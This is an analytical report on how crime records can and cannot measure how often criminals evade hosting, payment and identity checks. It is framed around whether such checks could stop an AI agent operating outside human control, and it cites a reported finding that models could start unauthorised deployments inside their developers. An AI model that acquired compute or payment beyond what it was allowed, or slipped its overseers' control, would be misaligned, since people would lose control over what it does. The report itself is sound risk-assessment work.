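# What Cybercrime Records Can and Cannot Show About How Often Criminals Get Past Compute and Payment Checks

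## Why a count of caught abuse is not a rate of evasion

Cybercrime for profit depends on services the offender does not own. A person who sells counterfeit pills by email needs a server to run the shop, a domain name that leads to it and a bank that accepts card payments. Ordinary companies sell these services, and many try to keep criminals out by screening applications for signs of fraud and closing accounts after complaints. Banks and crypto exchanges also ask new customers to prove who they are, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

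A service of this kind is a chokepoint because abusers need it and its provider can refuse them. Its porosity is the share of abusive attempts that get through. Each of these is a pass, whether or not anybody notices it. Police forces, security companies and academics have described many passes in detail. It is much harder to calculate porosity from those descriptions, because offenders who get in and stay unnoticed leave nothing to count, and the people who write up crimes seldom hear about the applicants a provider refused.

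How often criminals get past these checks matters to people who study the risks of AI, because an AI agent (an AI system that acts over many steps with little human direction) would need somewhere to run and some way to pay if it were to operate outside human control. According to a summary by Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, researchers at the evaluation group METR concluded in 2026 that models at four AI companies could already start small unauthorised deployments inside those companies, for instance to gain computing power. Renting servers from an outside company is a different problem, and criminals have the longest record of doing that under false pretences. If providers stop nearly all of these criminals, that is some reassurance about agents, but if they stop few, the checks would offer little protection against an agent of similar skill. How well agents do at identity checks is a separate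 question.

### Servers and merchant accounts

Hosting companies and cloud providers are compute chokepoints because they rent out the servers that criminal shops and attacks run on. The standard example of a payment chokepoint is the acquiring bank, which gives a seller the merchant account needed to take Visa or Mastercard.

The idea of comparing such services by how hard they are to replace draws heavily on a study of email spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected almost a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the infrastructure behind them and then bought goods from the shops. One case shows how many companies a single sale involved. On 27 October a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a domain bought from a Russian registrar nine days earlier and led to a server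 in Brazil. A payment page in Turkey took the card details, a bank in Baku collected the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai.

For each type of service, the researchers worked out how much spam would lose the shop it advertised if the busiest providers withdrew. Hosting was easy to replace, even though one Romanian company served over 10% of the advertised sites. There were thousands of other hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines, and a virtual server from a host that ignored complaints could cost as little as $30 a month. Three banks, however, handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. Even among the middlemen who front for risky sellers, the researchers found nobody willing to open an account in less than five days. They called payment a bottleneck, and the newspaper headline reproduced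 in UC San Diego's *Spam study in the New York Times* (2011) called credit cards a "choke point".

None of this measures how often sellers get past the banks' checks, although readers sometimes assume it does. Levchenko and colleagues bought from shops that were already open, so every seller in their data had a bank. They had no way to count the pill sellers who had applied for a merchant account and been refused. Three banks could serve nearly the whole market whether they accepted almost every applicant or turned most away.

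### A formula for porosity

Suppose that a provider blocked *B* abusive attempts in some period and later discovered *D* passes. Let *d* be the detection probability, that is, the chance that a pass later comes to light. If *D* is the detected part of all passes, the total number of passes is about *D*/*d*, and the total number of attempts is the blocked ones plus the passes. Porosity is therefore

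*p* = (*D*/*d*) / (*B* + *D*/*d*).

If a provider blocks 98,000 attempts and later detects 1,000 that got through, dividing 1,000 by the total of 99,000 gives an evasion rate of 1.0%. That rate is correct only if the provider eventually detects every attempt that got through.

| Detection probability (*d*) | Total passes | Total attempts | Porosity (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% |
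| 50% | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 20,000 | 118,000 | 16.9% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 198,000 | 50.5% |

The provider's logs are identical in all four rows. They contain *B* and *D*, but *d* can't be calculated from them because it depends on the passes that nobody noticed. A larger log would not help, because ten times as many blocked attempts and detected passes would leave the last column unchanged.

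The formula also depends on *B* and *D* meaning what their labels suggest, which in practice they may not. Fraud filters also refuse honest customers. If half of the 98,000 refusals were of honest customers, then at a detection probability of 50% the porosity would be 3.9% rather than 2.0%. Detection takes time, so *D* keeps growing for months after the period closes, and a recent quarter will look cleaner than an old one. Porosity measures a check's performance only against offenders who tried to pass it. It leaves out those who read the requirements and never applied, so it may be a poor guide to how many the check deterred.

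### From one attempt to usable resources

Even when porosity is measured well, it gives the success rate of a single attempt, and criminals can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a porosity of 2%, an offender who makes a hundred attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. A provider that counts attempts may therefore judge a check strong even though it does little to stop a persistent offender who needs only one account.

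The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent. If 2% of applicants hold documents that always get through and the other 98% never get through, porosity per attempt is still 2%, but a randomly chosen applicant who tries a hundred times also has only a 2% chance of success, because the extra tries add nothing. In real cases the chance is presumably between 2% and 87%, or higher if offenders learn from each refusal. Recognising returning applicants lowers it. Providers can rarely work out the figure from their logs, because they would have to link attempts to the people behind them, and competent offenders take care to prevent that.

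Getting a merchant account is also different from keeping it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed up the spam study by tracking for two years the merchant accounts of 40 affiliate programmes, the businesses that run the shops and pay spammers a commission. During that time brand owners had begun to make undercover purchases, identify the bank behind each sale and complain to the card networks. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. But the programmes could usually still take payments. After 48 accounts that had drawn complaints went dead, the next purchase from the same programme cleared at a different bank 69% of the time, cleared at the same bank 11% of the time and failed 21% of the time. After the 185 accounts that went dead without a complaint, the next purchase failed 18% of the time.

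So the complaints forced sellers to move, but on these numbers they barely changed a seller's chance of finding somewhere to move to. Counterfeit software may have been an exception. Brand owners pursued every new account in that trade, and 6 of 16 next purchases failed after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. The samples are small, but what people in the trade wrote at the time also suggests that complaints had more effect there. In late November 2011, the operators of one programme, OEMPay, announced that they were closing it while they looked for a new way to process payments. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programmes selling such software had closed.

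The average number of accounts an offender has open is the rate at which they gain accounts multiplied by how long each one lasts. An offender who makes 100 attempts a month at 2% porosity gains two accounts a month on average. If each account lasts two weeks, about one is open at any time, compared with about twelve if each lasts six months. A provider that shortened account life from six months to two weeks could therefore cut the offender's open accounts twelvefold without blocking any more applications.

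A count of successful passes also doesn't show how much the criminal obtained. A virtual server at $30 a month and a contract for a thousand machines each count as one pass. In payments, the bank may also take back part of the money the criminal thought was secure. McCoy and colleagues report that high-risk merchants commonly had 10% of their revenue held back for 90 to 180 days, and that a seller forced out of a bank could in many cases forfeit more than $1 million. For a question such as whether an AI agent could sustain itself on rented servers, how long access lasts and how much it provides may well matter more than whether the agent gets in, and most crime records describe both badly.

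### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Detection bias is the distortion that arises because a record holds only the abuse that somebody noticed. It matters because the offenders who are caught are likely to be the more careless ones rather than a random sample of all offenders.

Some of the pill sellers that McCoy and colleagues studied made themselves harder to detect by screening customers. When they began to lose merchant accounts because of undercover purchases, some programmes telephoned new customers to question them about their orders. Others asked for scans of driving licences and credit cards, or refused cards whose leading digits pointed to a bank that investigators used. The researchers had to work with several card issuers to keep buying. These precautions were expensive (one spammer complained that only about a tenth of his orders were now going through), so not every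 seller adopted them. Those who did became harder to connect to a bank, so a list of banks compiled from test purchases would tend to underrepresent them.

A made-up example shows how large the effect on porosity can be. Suppose the 1,000 detected passes in the earlier calculation came from two groups. Careless offenders made 1,000 passes, of which the provider detected 80%, and careful offenders made 10,000, of which it detected 2%. The provider now has 800 careless cases and 200 careful ones on file. An analyst who studies them will conclude that the typical offender is careless and easy to spot, and might reasonably put *d* at 80%, which gives a porosity of 1.3%. The true porosity is 10.1%, and more files of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate.

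Survivorship bias is the distortion that occurs when a record holds only the cases that passed an earlier filter. Here the filter is the check. A court file on a fraud ring may show how its members opened their bank accounts, but it leaves out people who tried the same method at the same branch, were refused and gave up. Because everyone in a collection of such files got past the check, anyone who uses the files to judge how well checks work will conclude that checks hardly work.

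The best-known treatment of this problem comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald wrote memoranda for a statistical research group at Columbia University on estimating the vulnerability of aircraft from damage to only the planes that returned. In the popular version, he tells the air force to put armour where the returning planes have no holes. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no armour advice in the memoranda, but Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later recalled the underlying point that planes hit in their most vulnerable parts were less likely to return and be inspected.

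The memoranda are more useful here than the legend because they set out what Wald needed to know. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, Wald (1980) began with the number of planes that took part in combat, so he knew how many were missing, but he showed that this was not enough to tell which parts were vulnerable. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, then either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal, and nobody can tell which from the returning planes alone. He needed outside information about where hits fall, which he proposed to get from the known spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets. In his hypothetical example, the engines made up 27% of a plane's surface but had only 19% of the hits on returning planes. Using this information and the overall loss rate, he calculated a 39% chance that a single hit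 on the engines would bring the plane down, compared with 5% for the fuselage.

A criminologist working from case files usually lacks both of the things that Wald had. The files don't show how many attempts were made or which methods offenders tried in the first place. If every convicted money launderer in a sample used shell companies, that may be because shell companies fool banks or because hardly anybody tried anything else.

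In the formula, ignoring the undetected passes means setting *d* to 100%, which gives a porosity of 1.0% in the example. Ignoring the blocked attempts means setting *B* to zero, which gives a porosity of 100% whatever the value of *d*. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Many records contain both, since a convicted launderer got past the bank but not the police. Whether the final estimate is too high or too low depends on which count the analyst divides by which.

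### The dark figure and the problem of enforcement

Criminologists call the number of offences missing from a record its dark figure, an idea that goes back to the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet in 1832. According to the encyclopedia article *Statistics*, Quetelet proposed assuming a nearly constant ratio between the offences that the authorities know about and the total. In the terms used above, he assumed that *d* does not change. An analyst who accepts this still cannot infer the level of crime from the records but can infer the trend, since twice as many detected passes would mean twice as many passes.

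The assumption is hard to defend where providers and police adjust their efforts. Suppose 20,000 passes occur every year and a provider detects 5% of them, or 1,000. After a scandal it doubles its investigations team and detects 10%. The record now shows 2,000 passes, and a reader of the annual report would conclude that abuse had doubled when it hadn't changed. A real increase in abuse is also one of the most common reasons to hire investigators, so a rising count may reflect more abuse, more enforcement, or both. For example, Visa tightened its rules in June 2011 and brand owners began to complain in bulk, so a count of closed merchant accounts would have risen even if the number of illegal pharmacies had stayed the same.

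Economists have tried to separate the rate of crime from the rate of detection statistically. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) starts from the fact that an offence appears in a record only if somebody commits it and somebody detects or reports it. The probability of a record is therefore the product of two unknown probabilities. A recorded rate of 1% could mean 2% crime and 50% detection, or 20% crime and 5% detection. To tell such cases apart, the paper uses outside variables that affect only one of the two probabilities. A period of enforced home working, for example, should expose companies to more attacks without making them more willing to report, while a new reporting law should increase reporting but not attacks. If records rise with home working, the model attributes the rise to crime, and it estimates both probabilities at once from many such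 changes.

They applied the method to cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons, St Gallen and Zug, using police data from 2016 to 2023 and 2024 respectively. In an average month, 0.03% of companies in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug reported an incident. The estimated true rates ranged from 2.4% to 17.9%, which would mean that more than 99% of incidents never reached the police. At the highest estimate, about 6,900 companies in St Gallen suffered an incident each month, while the police received about 13 reports.

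These estimates deserve a good deal of caution, as the paper acknowledges. The method recovered the right answer in simulated data, but those data were built so that each outside variable affected only crime or only reporting. The paper's tests on the Swiss data did not support that assumption. The test statistics were between 31 and 145, and anything above 6.63 counts against it. Stock market listing, for example, is supposed to affect only reporting, but a listed company may also attract more attackers. The results are also sensitive to the choice of variables. Adding company size to the variables that drive crime lowered the estimate for Zug from 9.8% to 2.4%. The estimate for St Gallen, 17.9% a month, seems high. If each month were independent of the next, about nine in ten companies there would suffer an incident each year, yet most of them have a single employee.

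Other methods also have problems. Capture-recapture infers the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists, but it requires assumptions about how the lists relate to each other. Studies of price-fixing cartels have estimated detection from how long cartels last. One that Bellert and colleagues discuss estimated that American cartels had a 13% to 17% chance of being discovered each year. But it used only cartels that the authorities had eventually uncovered, so the estimate is subject to the same detection bias it was meant to correct.

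The detection probabilities in these studies are too far apart to borrow one for the porosity formula. Bellert and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that victims report 15% of cyber incidents, while their own Swiss results imply between 0.10% and 0.43%. In the example with 98,000 blocked attempts and 1,000 detected passes, the Justice Department's figure would give a porosity of 6.4%, and the Swiss figures would give 70% to 91%. Both sources also concern companies deciding whether to report an attack to the authorities. A hosting company looking for bad customers among its own accounts has different evidence and motives, so its detection probability could be higher or lower than either.

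## Arrests, takedowns and vendor threat reports

Most of what outsiders know about how criminals obtain servers and bank accounts comes from court cases, police announcements and security companies' reports. For an offence to reach court, a victim usually has to notice and report it, the police have to record and investigate it, and someone has to make an arrest. Some offenders drop out at every step, and they differ from those who remain.

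### Noticing and reporting

Some victims never learn that anything happened. The best figures on how the others find out come from companies that clean up after break-ins. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report from the Google-owned firm Mandiant, covers intrusions its staff investigated in 2025. It reports that the victim's own people were the first to find evidence in 52% of cases, an outside party told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, so victims learn of almost all their completed attacks, whereas the theft of a copied customer database may not be noticed for years, if ever.

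The problem is worse at a chokepoint, because getting past a check often has no victim. If a fraudster rents a server under a false name and pays the bill, the hosting company loses nothing and has little reason to look. The deception usually comes to light only when somebody traces a later crime back to the server, so it usually goes unrecorded unless that crime is recorded and the tracing succeeds. Someone who rented a server under a false name and harmed nobody with it would hardly ever enter a crime record, and neither would an AI agent that rented a server only to run on it.

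Victims who do notice a crime often don't report it to the authorities. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), written by an expert panel that the US Congress requested, lists the answers that two government surveys let people choose from when asked why they didn't go to the police. These include not knowing they could, having lost little money, having a bank that dealt with the problem, thinking the police could do nothing, and being ashamed.

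Estimates of how many victims report are mostly guesses by officials. According to New America's *The Real Reasons Why Cybercrimes May Be Vastly Undercounted* (2018), the head of the FBI's internet complaint centre believed that its reports covered 10% to 12% of American cybercrimes. In 2016 the centre received 2,673 reports of ransomware and 17,416 of online extortion, with combined losses of about $17.4 million. The FBI thought ransomware payments alone were closer to $1 billion that year, so the reported losses would be under 2% of the true ones. If both estimates are right, the victims who paid most were the least likely to report, but the estimates may simply be inconsistent. The FBI later got a firmer figure for one ransomware gang, Hive, after gaining access to its servers and finding that about a fifth of its victims had reported.

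The police have not always encouraged reporting either. In 2015 an FBI agent told a security conference that the bureau often advised ransomware victims just to pay, although it later said this was not its policy.

### How American police data record cybercrime

For most of the history of American crime statistics, cybercrime had no category of its own. The National Academies panel traces this problem to the FBI's summary system, which ran from 1929 to the end of 2020. Local police reported the number of known offences for a few serious crimes, such as murder and burglary, but only the number of arrests for everything else. Cybercrime could be entered as a type of fraud or under "all other offenses", both of which were in the arrests-only group. A hacking case therefore added nothing to the national figures unless the police arrested someone. The system also kept only the most serious offence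 in each incident.

The replacement, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), records up to ten offences per incident and since 2014 has had separate codes for identity theft and hacking. But about a third of law enforcement agencies sent no NIBRS data in 2021 and 2022. The panel notes that these included the police departments of New York and Los Angeles. Fewer than one in ten agencies in Florida and Pennsylvania took part in 2022.

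Police officers can also mark any offence as involving a computer, in two ways. They can give "cyberspace" as the location, or they can tick "computer equipment" in a field about what the offender was suspected of using. The second field has an odd history. Its other options are alcohol and drugs, and the only examples in the latest manual concern drivers who were texting before a fatal crash. Lynn Addington, a member of the panel, counted how often police had used each marker in 2022:

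| Type of incident | Location "cyberspace" | Offender used "computer equipment" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1,714 | 1,921 | 823 |
| Identity theft | 23,305 | 13,436 | 6,232 |
| Extortion or blackmail | 5,140 | 4,769 | 2,062 |
| Simple assault | 72 | 2,005 | 25 |
| All incidents | 121,439 | 115,484 | 34,869 |

About 202,000 of the 11.2 million incidents in the file, or 1.8%, had at least one marker. Only 17% of the marked incidents had both. Even among marked hacking incidents, where one might expect officers to use both, the share was 29%. The file also lists 72 simple assaults as taking place in cyberspace, a location that the FBI's rules do not allow for assault. The panel concluded that the markers contain some information about cybercrime and a lot of noise.

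Stern (2025), in *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America*, gives the example of ransomware, which a police officer can record as extortion with both markers, though this does not appear to be common. Stern, who chaired the panel, also notes that a breach affecting a million customers could count as one crime or as a million.

The panel recommended that every NIBRS report include a compulsory field for the degree of computer involvement, with better training and instructions in the meantime. If the FBI adopts this, recorded cybercrime will probably jump in the first year even if criminals do nothing different. The field would still not show how often criminals get past compute and payment checks. NIBRS has no offence code for opening a cloud or merchant account under false pretences, and an officer who came across a case would presumably file it under fraud, impersonation or identity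 theft, along with many other kinds of crime.

### Investigation and arrest

Investigators pick cases they have some hope of closing. One well-documented example is the campaign against booters, which sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks to people with no technical skill, from a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) describe how the police chose which booters to target, a process they knew first-hand because some of them had helped. Every week they checked which booters worked and ranked the largest by number of attacks. Investigators made test purchases to confirm that the services were criminal.

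On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American companies had registered 43 of the domains, so a US agency could get them redirected. The FBI took no action against a booter whose servers and domains were all outside the United States. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain. Police seldom pursued the customers, whom they believed to be mostly minors.

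A researcher who relied on the resulting court files would learn about a handful of people who ran large, working services within reach of American or British police. Differences between offenders also compound across the steps. Suppose an offence by a careful offender is half as likely as one by a careless offender to get through each of the five steps from noticing to arrest. If the two groups commit equal numbers of offences, the careful group will account for only about 3% of the arrests.

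### Takedowns as evidence of persistence

Takedowns show how quickly offenders replace what they lose, which arrest files rarely do. The police choose the date of a takedown, so researchers can compare what happened before and after it.

Vu and colleagues used four counts of DDoS attacks from July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from networks of honeypots, decoy machines that imitate the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. The third came from alerts from customers of Netscout, a company that sells protection against such attacks. The fourth was the number of attacks booters advertised on their own websites, which the researchers recorded every Monday. They then fitted a statistical model to the weekly counts, allowing for trend and season, and tested whether attacks after the takedown were below what the model would otherwise predict.

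| Count of attacks | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall implied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout alerts (UDP attacks) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

The last column converts the paper's regression coefficients into percentages. UDP is the internet protocol that booters most often exploit, and Netscout's alerts showed no significant fall in other kinds of attack. The paper summarises the effect as a cut of 20% to 40%. All four falls were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Hopscotch honeypots, for example, runs from 3% to 62%. The true effect may also be smaller than estimated, because DDoS attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four series also dipped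 significantly in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

Whatever the size of the effect, attack numbers returned to their old level within about six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 took 13 domains belonging to 11 booters and had no clear effect on any of the four counts. A smaller operation in December 2018 had also reduced attacks for only a few weeks.

Many of the individual services came back even faster. Of the 48 booters in the first round, 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second round returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of those 11 had already survived the first round, and the operators who gave up easily had left by then. The rise in the share returning, from 52% to 100%, therefore reflects the survivorship bias that affects any study of repeat offenders, and doesn't show that booters had become harder to shut down.

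The researchers also measured the time between registering a new domain and getting the site working again. The median was eight hours in the first round and two in the second. Needing a new domain evidently did little to stop the operators, and some adapted to the way the police had used domain registration. The share of seized domains registered with American companies fell from 88% to 69% between the two rounds. However, nobody counted refused registrations, and the 23 booters that never returned are hard to interpret. The operators of two advertised their domains and code for sale or looked for freelance work. The rest went quiet, perhaps because their operators were frightened, bored or unable to find a new host.

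Payment channels seem to have been harder to replace. Vu and colleagues cite earlier work that found PayPal's closure of booters' accounts cut their revenue considerably and pushed them towards cryptocurrency. This fits the earlier finding that pill sellers had far fewer banks than servers to choose from.

Booters that came back online under new domains got 80% to 90% fewer visits than on their old ones, although the names were usually almost the same. The total number of attacks recovered mainly because new small booters opened and because the two largest services, which by their own figures were responsible for more than half of all attacks, had survived both rounds of takedowns. The trade as a whole was therefore much more persistent than many of the businesses in it. An AI agent that needed only computing power would have no customers to lose, so the hours a booter took to return are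 probably a better guide to how a takedown would affect it than the lost traffic.

Six weeks may also be too short to judge what the police achieved. Booter users on one hacking forum became more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that booting was illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while it rose elsewhere, but growth resumed soon after the advertisements ended. If teenagers were deterred from ever buying an attack, the four attack counts would show it only if there were many of them.

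### What a jump in reports means

Because each filter depends on people's attention, the number of reports can change quickly when the number of offences has not. Japan had an extreme jump in autumn 2026. In the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of data breaches by unauthorised access. It had received fewer than 200 a month in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools that search for weaknesses. The regulator's own table, in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives the monthly figures:

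| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Over 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate. There are several reasons to doubt that attacks rose as much. One is that the table counts reports, and a single attack can produce many. The regulator notes that when a company gives customer data to a contractor and the contractor is hacked, both may report the breach. On 13 November, a cyberattack on KARTE, an information distribution service, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company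 had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more than the 2,094 reports the regulator received between April and mid-October.

KARTE came too late to affect the October figure, but Japan has had a similar case before. Reports of leaked My Number data, the national identification numbers, rose from 334 in one fiscal year to 2,052 in the next. The Japan Times (2025) attributed the increase to an intrusion at one supplier of personnel software, MK System. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected, about twice the population, also counts many people more than once, as Xinhua noted in *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

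Attention rose sharply during the same 16 days. Companies must report a breach or suspected leak within three to five days of discovering it, so the date of a report depends on when the company discovered the problem rather than when the attacker got in. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), a minister warned the public about leaks on 6 October, ministries met on 8 October and agreed to alert the industries they supervise, and on 9 October the government told companies to check how they managed their web systems. Thousands of administrators presumably went through their logs that week. The number of people affected was still unknown in 24% of the October reports, compared with 6% in spring. The higher share is consistent with companies reporting before they investigated, though it is also normal for recent cases.

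Other features of the table point to a real increase. Reports had been climbing since June, well before the October warnings. The largest breaches also rose faster than the rest. There were 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in 16 days, compared with seven from April to June, an 18-fold increase in the daily rate.

If attacks had not increased, companies could have reported at most 11% of breaches in spring, even if they noticed and reported every breach in October. That is believable, given how low some estimates of reporting are. For leaks affecting more than a million people, the limit would be 6%, which is much harder to believe, but it is based on only seven spring cases, and several of the October cases may be the same attack reported twice. Both limits assume that the breaches reported in October happened that month. They would not apply if companies were finding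 and reporting break-ins from the past two years.

The dates of the intrusions would therefore help most. If most of the October reports concerned attackers who got in during September and October, attacks had probably surged, whereas dates spread over the previous year would point to a surge in checking. The regulator could also count attacks instead of reports by grouping the companies that share a hacked supplier. It could ask how each company found out, since a victim who received a ransom demand would have noticed in any month, but one who found an old log entry after the minister's warning might not have. An outside measure, such as the number of break-in attempts against decoy systems, doesn't depend on victims' attention.

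ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026) reports a second count, by the credit research company Tokyo Shoko Research, which found that leaks disclosed by listed companies and their subsidiaries had reached a record. This count is less independent than it looks, because the companies that disclosed the leaks heard the same warnings as everybody else.

Attacks very likely did increase, but probably by much less than ninefold. Either way, the figures are weak evidence of how porous the checks are, because they concern break-ins to company systems. Break-ins could rise because more people were attacking with servers they already had, even if hosting companies had not become easier to fool.

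### What security companies see and publish

Security companies learn of many incidents that never reach the police. Their reports are often the most detailed public account of how attackers work, including where they rent servers. But the companies collect this information in the course of selling products or services, which affects what it includes.

A vendor's figures depend first on who its customers are. Mandiant based its 2025 figures on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Its clients are organisations that suspected an intrusion and could pay for specialists, so they are unlikely to include a small business whose computer is sending spam. The mix of clients also changes, and in 2025 technology companies replaced financial ones as the largest group. If attackers treat the two groups differently, this change could shift the yearly averages even if no attacker changed methods.

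Sensors miss some kinds of attack. The Netscout alerts in the booter study came only from customers who had agreed to share them, and only for attacks the system rated as medium severity or worse. Vu and colleagues point out that a typical booter attack, which lasts five to ten minutes, may be too small to qualify. The honeypots in the same study recorded small attacks well, but only those that used amplification. This probably partly explains why estimates of the same takedown's effect ranged from 16% to 43% across sensors.

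Vendors also choose which cases to publish. A company that sells protection has more reason to write about a new and alarming group than about another customer with a stolen password, and it may not disclose methods it is still using to track somebody. AI companies make similar choices when they report misuse of their models. A comparison of 24 industry reports on DDoS attacks found that different companies' reports do not always agree even on basic trends.

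One way to judge how much a vendor sees is to compare its findings with a competitor's. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading sellers of threat intelligence. These companies charge large sums for lists of indicators, such as the internet addresses, domains and file fingerprints that attackers use, so that customers can block them. The two lists had almost nothing in common. Even for 22 attacker groups that both companies said they were tracking, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared on both lists, one company listed it about a month after the other on average.

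The obvious explanation is that each company saw only a small part of what these groups were using, but the two may also have watched different regions or industries, or had different standards for what to include. Attackers also change addresses often, so two companies could follow the same group in different weeks and list different servers. Whichever explanation is right, counting the servers on one company's list would greatly underestimate how many the group had rented. Customers don't seem to have pressed the companies much for better coverage. In interviews, security professionals who bought such lists cared more about saving their analysts' time.

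### Criminal totals that grow after publication

Blockchain-analysis firms work with unusually complete data, because every transaction on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's is recorded and visible to anyone. The record does not name the person behind each address, so the firms work out which addresses belong to criminals and add up the money those addresses received. As they identify more addresses, they raise the totals for earlier years.

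Vendors have made large upward revisions to their estimates of illicit crypto activity. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) estimated that illicit addresses received $46.1 billion in 2023. A year earlier, the company had estimated $24.2 billion for that year. It first estimated $40.9 billion for 2024 and had raised that to $57.2 billion by early 2026, according to Gizmodo. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports that a competitor, TRM Labs, raised its figure for 2023 from $34.8 billion to more than $58 billion.

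| Firm and year | First estimate | Later estimate | First as a share of later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion | 52% |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion | 72% |
| TRM Labs, 2023 | $34.8 billion | over $58 billion | under 60% |

These are rare cases in which one can put an upper limit on the detection probability of a published record. When Chainalysis first reported on 2023, it had found at most about half of the criminal money, because even its later estimate leaves out addresses that nobody has yet identified. The limit would be higher if the firm had added some innocent addresses by mistake. The share differs between years, so no fixed multiplier can correct the newest figure.

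Revisions can also reverse a trend. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was 11% below its total for 2023. The company warned that this apparent drop would probably prove wrong, and with its later estimate for 2024 the same comparison shows a rise of 24%. Readers of a new report are nearly always comparing a recent year that analysts have barely started studying with an older one they have studied for longer.

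The latest totals are far higher. Chainalysis reported at least $154 billion for 2025, and *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* (2026) gave $158 billion. The closeness of the two totals is weak evidence that either is complete, since both firms can miss the same addresses. Much of the increase came from sanctioned organisations, whose receipts rose by 694% in Chainalysis's data. A sanctions order makes payments to an organisation illicit whether or not its behaviour has changed. TRM Labs also attributes its record total partly to better identification of addresses.

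TRM Labs estimates that illicit money fell from 1.3% to 1.2% of the activity it could attribute to somebody, even as the amount rose. This figure has a denominator, but it is the criminal share of transactions. Measuring porosity would require the number of criminals who tried to open accounts at exchanges and the number who succeeded.

### Why dwell time leaves out the best-hidden intruders

Security reports often include how long attackers stay inside a network before anyone finds them, which Mandiant calls dwell time. Mandiant's global median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. This median covers only discovered intrusions, because the others don't yet have a final dwell time, so it doesn't show that half of all intruders last less than two weeks.

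Suppose attackers break into 100 companies and 60 of the companies find out, half of them within 14 days. The report will give a median dwell time of 14 days, although the companies found only 30 of the 100 intruders in that time. If the 40 undiscovered intruders stay longer than the rest, the median for all 100 is roughly the 50th-shortest stay, which could be much longer than 14 days. If only 40 companies had found out, the median for all 100 would be unknown, because more than half of the intruders would still be inside.

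A rising median is therefore ambiguous. If investigators in the example got better at detection and found 20 more intruders who had each been inside for a year, the reported median would go up. The change from 11 to 14 days might mean that attackers hid better, that defenders uncovered more old cases, or that Mandiant had a different mix of clients. Ransomware lowers the median however vigilant the victim is, because in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the attacker told the victim about the intrusion, at a time the attacker chose. Mandiant also describes espionage groups that use unmonitored equipment to stay as long as possible, and these intruders are the most likely to be missing from the median.

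The same problem arises when a cloud provider or bank measures how long abusive accounts last. If it averages only the accounts it has closed, it leaves out those still open, which are likely to be the longest-lived. Medical researchers count patients who are still alive at the end of a study as having survived at least that long. A provider could do the same for abusive accounts it had identified but not yet closed. The researchers who followed pill sellers' merchant accounts could do this because they had found those accounts by buying from the shops. A provider cannot do it for an abusive account it mistakes for an honest customer's.

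## Seized servers, leaked databases and public ledgers

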